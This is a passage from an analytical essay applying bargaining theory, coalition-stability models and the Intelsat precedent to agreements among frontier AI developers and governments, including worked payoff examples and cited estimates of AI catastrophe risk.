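In the second column, members would join a consortium even if it were more dangerous than the race, because saving 0.8 on a surviving value of 3 compensates them for about 26 extra points of risk. In the third column, the ceiling stays just below the risk of the race but still rises as the race becomes more dangerous. A consortium can therefore meet the participation condition while running a risk that would seem outrageous if the race were not worse. Its members could also cite the danger of the race to justify the risk of their own plan.

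Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more reassuring result, in which high risk deters racing. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and both risk disaster whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Among the equilibria they study, only racing is possible when this risk is low, both racing and pacing are possible when it is intermediate, and only pacing is possible when it is high. Under pacing, firms that start level with safety knowledge advance no faster than it does, which carries no risk in the model.

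The two results are compatible. Fudenberg and Koh describe how fast firms choose to go when each controls its own speed, whereas the acceptable range covers everything members would put up with rather than race. Danger can make members want a safer plan and also make them willing to sign a bad one if they see no other on offer.

### When members disagree about the risk

So far, the members have had the same estimate of p, but published estimates of AI risk differ widely. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published by the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project in August 2026, uses as an example a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development goes at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of such a takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers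 report medians of 5 to 10 percent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent.

Members can sign the same plan without agreeing on its risk, since each compares its own estimate for the plan with its own estimate for the race. But a member that thinks the race is fairly safe has little to gain from slowing down. If the consortium pays the same development costs as the race, a member that expects half of the control either way will reject every plan unless it puts the risk of the race above about 16 percent. A government that used the researchers' medians for AI in general as its estimate for the race would then refuse to sign. If the consortium saves the 0.8, the same government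 would sign even if it put the risk of the race at 5 percent, and would accept a plan with a risk of 2.3 to 29 percent, largely because the plan saves money.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* shows that the benefit of coordination depends heavily on the estimated risk of racing. If that risk is 75 percent, a common rule for the laboratories lowers it to 5.8 percent. If it is 25 percent, the rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The risk under the rule is nearly the same in both cases, but the reduction is 69 percentage points in the first and 21 in the second.

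### Catastrophe as something beyond trade

Some people object to weighing a catastrophe against profit or power. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry guards strictly against risks hundreds of times less likely. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. They accept that a halt would mean giving up useful AI, ending the United States' lead and causing losses for industry, but they consider racing worse.

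The participation condition can account for members who fear catastrophe much more. Suppose each member loses a further 10 in a catastrophe, on top of everything it had. If both expect an even race with a 40 percent risk, the range changes from 1.0–66 percent to 0.3–46 percent. As the extra loss grows without limit, the floor falls toward zero and the ceiling toward 40 percent, the risk of the race. The ceiling never falls below that, because even a party that cares only about avoiding catastrophe would choose a 39 percent risk over a 40 percent one. Unlike in Tan's model of the last stage of a race, the size of the loss does not cancel out here, because the consortium and the race carry different risks.

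An absolute limit on risk is a separate requirement. If the limit were 10 percent, the optimistic leader and its partner could still agree on a plan with a risk between 3 and 10 percent. A 1 percent limit would rule out any agreement because the leader's floor is 3.0 percent. Supporters of a 1 percent limit would have to make delay less harmful or make the leader's racing option less attractive. They could also argue that the leader has misjudged the race.

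### Outsiders who bear the risk

People outside the consortium would also suffer in a catastrophe, but they have no vote on the plan, and the participation condition doesn't include their losses. An outsider who values survival at 1, gets no strategic control and pays no development costs would value a race with a 40 percent risk at 0.6. For this person, a consortium is an improvement only if its risk is below 40 percent. Its members would accept a risk of up to 66 percent, so any plan with a risk between 40 and 66 percent would benefit them at the outsider's expense.

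Fudenberg and Koh make a similar simplification by assuming that disaster harms firms only by ending their profits. They note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they also counted the losses to society. However, delay also harms outsiders. In Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), customers give up 11.5 percent of the AI services they would have received during the most dangerous period, which lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent. Patients waiting for an AI-designed treatment might also want a faster plan than the members do.

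The public's preferences are only partly known. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That suggests a maximum acceptable risk far below 66 percent, although respondents did not have to weigh the drawbacks of delay. The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set risk thresholds alone. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a think-tank report, finds that in industries such as aviation and nuclear energy, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable by weighing a technology's benefits against its harms. The developer then has to show that its product is safe enough. A consortium that consults only its own members skips the government agency's decision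 about how much risk is acceptable.

### The proposed cap of 1 percent a month

The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government could limit each leading AI company to, for example, a 1 percent existential risk per month, as judged by third-party assessors. This limit is less strict than it sounds next to the ranges above, because those give the total risk over the whole plan. One company that runs a 1 percent risk every month for a year accumulates about 11 percent, and three such companies together accumulate about 30 percent.

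In the AI Futures Project's example, which has three companies at the frontier, the cap reduces the total risk from 75 percent to around 40 percent. At 1 percent a month each, the three companies reach 40 percent after 17 months, but they would reach 59 percent if the slowdown stretched that period to 30 months. A monthly cap therefore limits the total risk only if it comes with limits on the number of companies and on the time they spend at that level of risk.

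A total risk of 40 percent would be acceptable to the first two members in the table of ranges, whose ceilings are 66 and 49 percent, but not to the leader with a ceiling of 22 percent. If three companies each ran a risk of 1 percent a month, their total would pass that ceiling after about eight months. To stay under it for 30 months, they would have to average less than 0.3 percent a month each.

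The AI Futures Project also ties its cap to the race. It suggests, as one option, setting the target at what the United States could achieve on its own if China did not regulate, and relaxing it if China accelerated. The American government would thus allow more risk when facing a more threatening rival, much as a consortium's ceiling rises when the race is more dangerous. The proposal concerns domestic regulation. The AI Futures Project expects that an international agreement could gain years or even decades, compared with about one year for the United States alone.

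It also admits that its threshold is "enormously high" by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Whether a consortium could come near such a standard depends on how losses from delay grow as risk falls. With d(p) at 0.02/p, a total risk of one in a million would mean a loss of 20,000 for each member, thousands of times what it stands to gain. If each halving of the risk added 0.1 to the loss instead, the same plan would be worth 1.14 to each member, slightly more than the 1.00 it could expect from an even race.

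## How fallback payoffs shape the terms that are agreed

Two parties that both prefer an agreement to a race can usually choose from many terms. Suppose A expects to win 70 percent of the control in a race with a 40 percent risk, and B expects the other 30 percent. Racing is then worth 1.48 to A and 0.6 × 2.2 − 0.8 = 0.52 to B. A pause with a 10 percent risk is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.4 = 5.0 to the two together, where 6 is the value of both parties' survival and all of the control. This total is the same however they divide the control.

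A would rather sign than race even if it got only 22 percent of the control. B would sign even if it got none, because survival under the pause is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7 to it, more than the 0.52 it expects from racing. Any division that gives A between 22 and 100 percent therefore meets the participation condition. Bargaining theory addresses where in this range the parties will settle and how much the racing option affects the result.

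### Nash's solution

Economists long put the outcome of bargaining down to a vague "bargaining ability", as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) recount in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey of the field. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash instead set out four conditions that an agreement between two rational parties should meet:

- No other agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off.
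- Parties in identical positions get identical payoffs.
- The result does not depend on the units in which each party measures its payoff.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the result.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. Under this rule, the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, where each party's gain is its payoff from the agreement minus its fallback payoff.

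For a total that the parties can divide freely, the rule takes a simple form. Let T be the joint value of the agreement, and a and b the fallback payoffs of A and B. The *surplus*, S, is what the agreement adds for both together, T − a − b. If A gains g, B gains S − g, and the product of their gains is

g × (S − g) = S²/4 − (g − S/2)².

The right side is largest when g is half of S. Each party therefore gets its fallback payoff plus half the surplus, which for A comes to

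(T + a − b) / 2.

In the example, the surplus is 5.0 − 1.48 − 0.52 = 3.0. A gets 1.48 + 1.5 = 2.98 and B gets 0.52 + 1.5 = 2.02. Because A has the better racing option, it gets 0.48 more than it would from an even split of the full 5.0.

To receive 2.98, A needs about 63 percent of the control under the agreement, less than the 70 percent it expects from racing. Control is worth less in a race because there is a 40 percent chance that a catastrophe will destroy it. A's lead of 40 percentage points in the race therefore gives it a lead of only 27 points in the agreement.

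Only the difference between the two fallback payoffs affects the split. If racing became worse for both parties by the same amount, the terms would stay the same. But a higher risk of catastrophe lowers A's fallback payoff more than B's, because A has more control to lose. At a 20 percent risk, A would get 3.14 and B 1.86, and at 60 percent, A would get 2.82 and B 2.18. A leader that persuades everyone that racing is dangerous therefore makes an agreement more likely but weakens its own claim to better terms.

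The simplest agreement would have both parties stop where they are. If that preserved A's 70 percent share of control, A would get 3.22 and B 1.78, as in the earlier example of unequal shares. Both would do much better than in a race, but A would gain 1.74 and B only 1.26. By Nash's rule, B could ask for 0.24 in compensation, or about 7 percentage points of control. B might still accept the freeze without compensation, because it avoids an argument about what each side would have got by racing.

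That argument could be hard to settle. If A and B each expect to win 70 percent of the control, each will claim 2.98, for a total of 5.96 when only 5.0 is available. Yet each would accept anything above 1.48, so there is plenty of room for a deal. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, allows for this kind of failure between AI systems negotiating over, for example, how to allocate computing power. In his model, one system may commit to demanding 50 percent and the other to demanding 70. Because these demands add up to more than 100 percent, each system then does whatever it said it would do if bargaining failed. He deliberately does not assume that the parties will reach Nash's solution or any other.

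### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected Nash's fourth condition in 1975. In their solution, each party gains in proportion to the most it could gain from any agreement that the other would accept. When the parties can divide the total freely, the most either could gain is the whole surplus, so the result is again 2.98 and 2.02. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, note that all the well-known solutions give the same result in this case if the parties are indifferent to risk.

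The two solutions differ once something limits what a party can get. Suppose A's legislature would never ratify an agreement that left A with less than half the control, and the parties cannot compensate each other with money. B can then gain at most 1.98, by getting half the control, and A can gain at most 2.82, by getting all of it. If they divide the surplus of 3.0 in proportion to these maximum gains, A gets 3.24 and B gets 1.76. Nash's solution still gives A 2.98 and B 2.02, because the legislature has ruled out only divisions that the parties would not have chosen.

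With that limit in place, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also responds less to A's racing option. If A's payoff from racing rose by 0.1, A would get about 0.02 more from the agreement, compared with 0.05 more under Nash's rule. Part of the leader's advantage would come from its domestic politics rather than its ability to race.

### When racing means leaving the talks

In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled the negotiation process, which Nash's solution does not describe. In his model, two parties take turns making offers. A party that rejects an offer can make its own after a delay, and each delay multiplies the value of an agreement by δ, a number slightly below 1.

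Suppose that the party making an offer can keep a share x of the total. If the other party rejects the offer, it can keep x itself one round later, which is worth δx to it now. The first party therefore has to offer δx and keeps x = 1 − δx, so that

x = 1 / (1 + δ).

If δ is 0.99, the party that makes the first offer gets 50.25 percent of the total. This advantage disappears as the delay between offers shrinks, and two equally patient parties then split the total evenly. Otherwise, the more patient party gets more. For example, if A discounts the future at 10 percent a year and B at 20 percent, A gets two-thirds. A company with impatient investors may therefore get worse terms than a government.

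Now suppose that a party can race only by rejecting an offer and then leaving the talks for good. The payoff from racing is then an *outside option*. If A and B are equally patient, each can expect 2.5 by continuing to negotiate. A would get only 1.48 by leaving, so B can ignore A's threat to leave, and they split the 5.0 evenly. According to the *outside option principle*, an outside option affects the agreement only if it is worth more than the party would get by continuing to negotiate. If A could get more than 2.5 by racing, B would have to match that amount but would not have to offer more.

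The table compares this principle with Nash's rule for three races. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| A's expected share of control and the risk of the race | Payoffs from racing | Nash's rule, with racing as the fallback | Outside option principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 40% risk | 1.48, 0.52 | 2.98, 2.02 | 2.50, 2.50 |
| 70%, 20% risk | 2.24, 0.96 | 3.14, 1.86 | 2.50, 2.50 |
| 85%, 20% risk | 2.72, 0.48 | 3.62, 1.38 | 2.72, 2.28 |

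The principle depends on the rules of the talks. In the model behind it, a party must hear its rival's offer before leaving, so the rival always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. Binmore and colleagues report in their survey that Avner Shaked changed this rule in 1987 to let a party leave as soon as its own offer was rejected, as in a quick deal by telephone. The party could then present its offer as final. Shaked found some equilibria in which the other side believes the threat to leave and others in which it does not. Binmore and colleagues also note that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options with a somewhat different model.

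### Which rule fits talks about AI

Which of the two rules applies depends on what each party gets until they agree. For wage talks during a strike, the survey recommends using what the firm and its workers each receive during the strike as their fallback payoffs. A strike stops production, but AI developers usually keep training models while their representatives negotiate, so talks that never end have the same result as a race. A gets its racing payoff of 1.48 without leaving the talks, so that is its fallback payoff and Nash's rule applies.

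Nash's rule also applies if the parties mainly fear that something beyond their control will end the talks, such as a change of government or a breakthrough by a developer. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, study one model in which impatience pushes the parties to agree and another in which the risk of a breakdown does. In both, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to agree becomes very small, provided the right fallback payoffs are used. In the breakdown model, these are the payoffs the parties would get if talks ended, which here are the payoffs from racing.

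Racing becomes an outside option if both parties stop development during the talks. Even then, the talks could break down against their wishes, which would give the race some influence over the terms. Suppose that neither party gains anything from the standstill itself, that both discount the future at a rate of 10 percent a year, and that the talks break down at a rate of 30 percent a year. By a formula in the survey, each party's fallback payoff is then its payoff from racing multiplied by

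breakdown rate / (breakdown rate + discount rate) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

That gives fallback payoffs of 1.11 for A and 0.39 for B, and a split of 2.86 for A and 2.14 for B. The standstill moves the terms only a quarter of the way from Nash's split to an even one, because the talks are so likely to break down.

A standstill could even help the leader. If it worked as well as the final agreement and preserved A's lead, A would get 3.22 by letting the talks drag on and would have no reason to accept less. B therefore has reason to want a deadline on any standstill, or to insist that it start only once the main terms are settled.

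Neither rule applies if A can make a single final offer, as the leading country does in Gan's game. A could then demand all the control, and B would accept, since 0.7 is better than the 0.52 it would get from racing. Binmore and his co-authors are sceptical of such ultimatums, because B can dismiss one as "mere bombast" unless A would rather race than hear a counter-offer. In the example, A would rather hear the counter-offer, because almost any that B is likely to make would be worth more to A than the 1.48 it would get from racing.

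Nash's rule with racing as the fallback seems the better starting point for talks held while development continues. It implies that a leader can get better terms without threatening to leave, because the other side needs the race to stop more than the leader does. But a month of racing adds risk and expense for both sides, which reduces what they have left to negotiate over. The figure of 5.0 assumes that they settle before racing has used up much of that.

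### What the leader receives in practice

An agreement has to turn A's extra 0.48 into actual terms. If control depended only on computing power, the agreement could do this with a quota of 63 percent for A and 37 percent for B. The parties could instead set equal quotas and give A a larger share of the revenue from a joint project. A could also get more votes in the body that runs the agreement, a higher cap on the size of its training runs, or a later start date that lets it finish a model it is already training.

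These terms can be worth the same to A but have different effects on the two parties' joint value. Moving revenue from B to A leaves the joint value at 5.0. A higher cap or a later start date lets A develop more dangerous systems, which raises the risk for both. If either change raised the catastrophe probability from 10 to 14 percent, the joint value would fall to 0.86 × 6 − 0.4 = 4.76. By Nash's rule, A would then get 2.86 and B 1.90, each 0.12 less than with a revenue transfer.

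The leader, A, may still prefer the higher cap because B could stop sharing revenue in a few years, whereas A would have a more capable model as soon as it was trained. Competition law may also make it hard for rival companies to share revenue. If the parties cannot reliably compensate the leader with money or votes, its racing option can make the agreement more dangerous as well as less equal.

### How closely people follow the theory

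*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the outside option principle in the laboratory against the common practice of treating an outside option as the fallback payoff in Nash's solution. In the running example, the two rules give A 2.5 and 2.98 respectively. The paper reports that the outside option principle performed well against the usual practice. This supports the distinction between what a party can get by leaving and what it gets if the talks fail, but it does not show that the leader's advantage disappears when development continues during the talks.

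In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) measured how much fallback payoffs affect the terms. Pairs of people divided a sum of money, and each person's fallback payoff was a random amount between 5 and 45 percent of that sum. Both people knew both amounts. In one version, each person made one demand at the same time as the other, and both received their fallback payoffs if the demands together exceeded the sum. In the other, they could exchange proposals freely until time ran out.

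Under Nash's rule, a person whose fallback payoff rises by £1 should end up with 50p more. In Anbarci and Feltovich's experiment, the increase was about 20p with simultaneous demands and 30p with free bargaining. Changes in the other person's fallback payoff also had less effect than predicted. Across both kinds of change, people responded about 40 percent as strongly as the theory predicts with simultaneous demands and about 60 percent as strongly with free bargaining. The weak response persisted in later rounds and when the stakes changed moderately. Risk aversion could not explain it, but a simple model in which people also care about each other's payoffs could.

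If AI negotiators responded to fallback payoffs 60 percent as strongly as predicted, A's advantage over an even split would shrink from 0.48 to 0.29. A would get 2.79 and the other party 2.21.

In their 2017 paper, Anbarci and Feltovich looked for conditions in which people fully exploit a strong position. The 176 participants, mostly students at the University of Aberdeen, bargained in pairs over £10. They earned their fallback payoffs by translating strings of letters into numbers, at 15p a string, and some had a harder version of the task. Those who bargained freely had about two minutes to exchange proposals and could not send other messages. In about a quarter of the pairs, one person had earned a fallback payoff of more than £5, so they would have lost money by agreeing to an even split.

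When participants could bargain freely and one of them had earned more than £5, they responded to their fallback payoffs about as strongly as the theory predicts. Otherwise, they responded less and strongly favored an even split. In a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, many participants agreed to split the money equally even when one of them gave up a much larger fallback payoff to do so. However, those participants bargained face to face and had to sign a joint record of the result, which may have made them reluctant to seem greedy.

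In the running example, an even split would leave A worse off than a race only if racing were worth more than 2.5 to A. A leader with a weaker racing option might therefore get less than Nash's rule predicts, while a leader with a stronger one might get the full predicted share. But the participants knew exactly how much money was available and what each would get without a deal, whereas governments would have to estimate both. Governments also cannot see whether they have divided strategic control evenly. Any tendency towards equal splits would probably affect terms they can compare, such as caps or votes, and equal caps can have very unequal effects.

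### The case of Intelsat

A real example comes from satellite communications. In 1964, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat, an international organisation that would own and run a global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines it as a precedent for a joint project to build AGI. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

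The United States could have built the satellite system alone. It had a large technological lead, and COMSAT, the company the US government had set up for the purpose, raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before the founding agreement existed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that their technology was not good enough, so they decided to negotiate the best terms they could get.

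Under the interim agreement of 1964, the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes. Its share could fall as new countries joined, but never below 50.5 percent, so nothing could pass without it. COMSAT also managed the system. Votes depended on each country's expected use, a formula that looked neutral but favored the strongest party. The founders estimated use from international telephone traffic and also counted long-distance domestic calls, which raised the American share further because of traffic with places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

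On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States still needed 12.5 percent of the votes from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. On some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. According to Forethought, members made most decisions unanimously in practice.

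The United States had a weaker bargaining position than its technological lead suggests, because racing ahead was possible but not very attractive. The government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries, and imposing a system would have undermined both aims. It also needed other countries to reserve radio frequencies and to build or host ground stations. For these reasons, it committed to an international system before its future partners had put any real pressure on it.

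The Europeans accepted the interim terms partly because the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones later. All sides expected the American lead to shrink and the European bargaining position to improve, so the American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in 1973. It limited the United States to 40 percent of the votes, however much it used the system, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. It also created a procedure for approving separate regional systems, which the interim agreement had not allowed.

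This history fits the idea that terms follow fallback payoffs, but it doesn't show how strong the effect was. The permanent terms came before Europe could launch its own communications satellites. A French and German satellite reached orbit in 1974 on an American rocket, and the first European launcher followed in 1979. Europe's expected progress may have mattered more than its existing technology, but the growing membership and the promise that all members would help decide policy may also have mattered. Vote shares are also an imperfect measure of what each country gained. For example, by 1973 Intelsat had already built the kind of system the US government wanted, with satellites in fixed positions above the Earth that could also serve developing countries.

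The American veto in Intelsat may have mattered as much as the number of votes. Research by Luis Miller, Maria Montero and Christoph Vanberg, summarised by the University of Nottingham, shows that a better fallback always raises a party's payoff when everyone must agree. When a majority is enough, a better fallback can lower that party's payoff, because the others may gain more from a deal that leaves it out. The veto prevented Intelsat's other members from making a deal without the United States.

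Forethought concludes that weighted votes, with larger majorities for important decisions, could let the United States keep primary control of an AGI project while giving its allies real influence. It also recommends starting with a few countries and an interim agreement. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* makes a specific proposal based on these lessons, with Intelsat as its preferred model. The proposal would give the United States 52 percent of the votes, close to the minimum it was guaranteed in Intelsat in 1964.

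Bargaining positions would be different for AGI. The United States depends on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and on ASML, a Dutch company that makes essential chipmaking equipment, so its allies could ask for more than the Europeans could in 1964. Forethought expects this to make an agreement more attractive to both sides but perhaps slower to negotiate. AGI's military value would also make the United States less willing to share the technology. In 1964, the Americans gave up later influence for early control, which made sense for a country that expected its lead to shrink. A government that expects its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to promise its partners better terms later.

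## Agreements with many members, and what happens when one leaves

An agreement between two parties ends when one leaves. With three or more, the remaining parties have to decide whether to keep holding back or start racing again, and how well the leaver does depends on their decision. A party thinking of leaving therefore has to predict how the others will react. Economists who study environmental treaties have disagreed since the 1990s about what reaction it should expect.

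Suppose three equal developers agree to hold back, with the same values and costs as in the running example. Any developers that race divide all the control among themselves, and if none race, all three share it equally. The probability of catastrophe with up to two racers is also the same as in the running example, and we assume a third racer raises it only slightly, to 45 percent.

| Number racing | Catastrophe probability | Payoff of each racer | Payoff of each developer that holds back |
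|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | – | 0.9 × (1 + 4/3) − 0.2 = 1.9 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 | 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| 3 | 45% | 0.55 × (1 + 4/3) − 0.8 = 0.48 | – |

Each of the three developers gets 1.9 from the agreement. One that leaves to race gets 3.2 if the other two continue to hold back, but 0.48 if they respond by racing.

Larger agreements are more tempting to leave, as long as the other members stay in. A member that races alone gains 0.7 over mutual restraint in an agreement of two, 1.3 in an agreement of three, and 2.1 in an agreement of ten. The gain grows because each member's share of control under the agreement shrinks as the membership grows, while the reward for racing alone stays the same.

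### Treaties that hold together by themselves

An agreement is *internally stable* if no member would gain by leaving, and *externally stable* if no outsider would gain by joining. D'Aspremont and colleagues introduced these conditions in 1983 to study price-fixing cartels, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026). Economists usually apply them to one party at a time and assume that the other members stay together.

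If the remaining developers continue to hold back, the agreement among all three is not internally stable, because a member gets 1.9 by staying and 3.2 by leaving. An agreement between two developers, with the third racing outside it, is stable both internally and externally. A member gets 0.6 and would get only 0.48 by leaving, because everyone would then race. The outsider gets 3.2 and would get only 1.9 by joining. The only stable agreement therefore leaves one developer with all the control.

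*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that treaties no third party can enforce can do little when many countries share a resource. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) illustrates one of Barrett's models with ten identical countries that share a polluted environment. Each country pays for its own clean-up, but all ten benefit from it. Acting alone, each country cleans up 40 units and gets a net benefit of 3,800. If all ten maximised their joint benefit, each would clean up 400 units and get 20,000. But a country that left this treaty would get 32,600, because it would save most of its costs while each of the other nine cut its clean-up only from 400 to 360 units.

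In this model, the largest stable treaty has the same size however many countries there are. Let N be the number of countries and k the number that sign. Measured in units of 400, a member gets

N + k²/2 − k

and by leaving it would get

N + k² − 3k + 3/2.

A member does at least as well by staying as by leaving when (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, where k is the number of members, so no more than three countries will stay in the treaty. With three members out of ten, the countries' total benefit rises from 38,000 to 57,200, an increase of about 12 percent of the gain from full cooperation. Each member gets 4,600, and each outsider gets 6,200.

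In this model, the remaining members punish a member that leaves by cleaning up less. The punishment is credible because it serves their own interests. But when there are many members, losing one hardly changes how much cleanup is best for the rest, so the punishment is too small to deter anyone from leaving.

Later work has looked for ways around this result. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2022), in *Stable IEAs when countries choose emission and abatement separately*, describe a "paradox of cooperation" in which larger treaties become stable if the members move first and outsiders respond, but improve welfare very little. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, tries to explain why some real treaties have attracted many members. He drops the assumption that members maximise their joint benefit, because it leads to ambitious targets that make free-riding more attractive.

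A treaty can also penalise countries that stay out. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, but warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. In an example by Grabisch and colleagues, a charge for leaving can lead to a larger stable treaty. If the others would not respond to a member leaving, the charge would have to be at least 1.3 to hold the three developers together, which is more than two-thirds of what the agreement is worth to a member.

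### When the other members give up too

Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities*, reach a far more optimistic conclusion. They assume that if some countries leave an agreement, the remaining countries each act on their own. They show that, in this case, there is an agreement among all the countries, with payments between them, that no group would gain by leaving. Economists call the set of such agreements the *γ-core* (gamma-core).

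The agreement among the three developers passes this test. A developer now expects 0.48 from leaving instead of 3.2, so it prefers to stay and receive 1.9. Two developers that left together could get at most 0.7 each, even if one raced, the other held back and they shared the proceeds. With the same payoffs, the agreement is therefore stable if the remaining developers are expected to race when one leaves, but not if they are expected to hold back.

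Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, stress that any theory of such agreements has to specify what a member that leaves should expect from the others. Grabisch and colleagues report an intermediate view, from earlier work by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, that a farsighted country should not expect the treaty either to survive intact or to collapse completely. In the three-developer example, leaving is not worthwhile for a developer that puts the chance of a collapse at 48 percent or more.

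### Whether the threat to dissolve is credible

Once one developer has left, the other two get 0.6 each if both hold back and 0.48 each if both race. Carrying out the threat to race would therefore hurt them, so a developer considering leaving might not believe it.

Chander (2003), in *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation*, answers this objection with an example of three countries that each get 1/3 from a joint agreement. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the leaver gets 3/8 and the others get 1/8 each. If the other two break up, all three get nothing. Although the two would each give up 1/8 by breaking up, Chander argues that it is their better choice if the countries can negotiate again, because the leaver then has nothing to gain by staying outside and all three return to the agreement. For the two, 1/3 after a delay is better than 1/8 now, unless the delay destroys more than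 five-eighths of the value of that 1/3.

The same reasoning applies to the three developers. Suppose that if the remaining two start racing, the leaver might agree to restore the original terms, worth 1.9 to each developer, and that otherwise the race runs to its end. Racing is then better for the two if the chance of restoring the agreement is above 8 percent. If the interruption reduced the value of the restored agreement by a fifth, they would need a chance of about 11 percent.

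Chander accepts that very impatient countries might settle for a partial agreement. He also notes that in a theory by Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra, where groups can split but never merge again, the two remaining countries stay together. An AI race may sometimes be closer to this second case, because it could end in a catastrophe or a decisive lead before the developers can negotiate again. A developer that has trained a much more capable model may also see no reason to return to equal terms.

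However, the remaining AI developers may race again even if they have no hope of restoring the agreement. If one of the two holds back, the other gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by holding back. If one races, the other gets 0.48 by racing and 0.4 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both will race unless something binds them to each other. Even if they acted as a pair, they would do better to let one race and share the gains than to both hold back. The developer that left would then get 1.0, which is still less than the 1.9 it gave up.

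In this example, a collapse is therefore more credible than continued restraint, provided the others notice the departure while they can still catch up. But a false alarm would be just as likely to cause a collapse. If two developers wrongly concluded that the third had left, all three could fall from 1.9 to 0.48 even though none of them had wanted to leave.

Real treaties give some support to both assumptions. Chander points to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on nuclear testing, which can enter into force only if all current and potential nuclear powers join. This condition prevents countries from relying on a partial agreement, but it also lets any one of them block the treaty, which has never entered into force. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect in 2005 without the United States. Its other members carried on after Canada withdrew, as did the other members of the Paris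 Agreement after the United States left. Climate treaties seem to fit the assumption that the rest stay together, but they may be a poor guide to AI, because a country that keeps cutting its emissions does not give strategic control to the one that left.

### Why several laboratories race harder than two

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models the temptation to speed up among competing laboratories in one country. Three equal laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The model runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them would have earned. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a valuable business, and one also wins a prize, which Gan describes as commercial leadership, worth three times as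 much as one business.

A head start improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance, compared with one-third if all three are level. Another month of delay therefore has a price, and a laboratory accepts it only if the reduction in risk is large enough. The required reduction is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

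where N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. The contest's sensitivity to a head start, κ, is 7.5 percent a month, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, here one half. The term N × r comes to 0.75 percent. It is three times the discount rate because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds to the industry. The contest adds 7.5 percentage points, which gives the 8.3 percent mentioned earlier. Under a common rule, all the laboratories slow down together and nobody's chance of winning changes, so only the discount rate remains.

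| Laboratories | Required reduction in risk per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Any number, common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Each additional laboratory gives the others one more rival to win the prize from, and it also leads every laboratory to take into account a smaller share of the danger it creates. These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory adds danger of its own, the laboratories may spend less on capability as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

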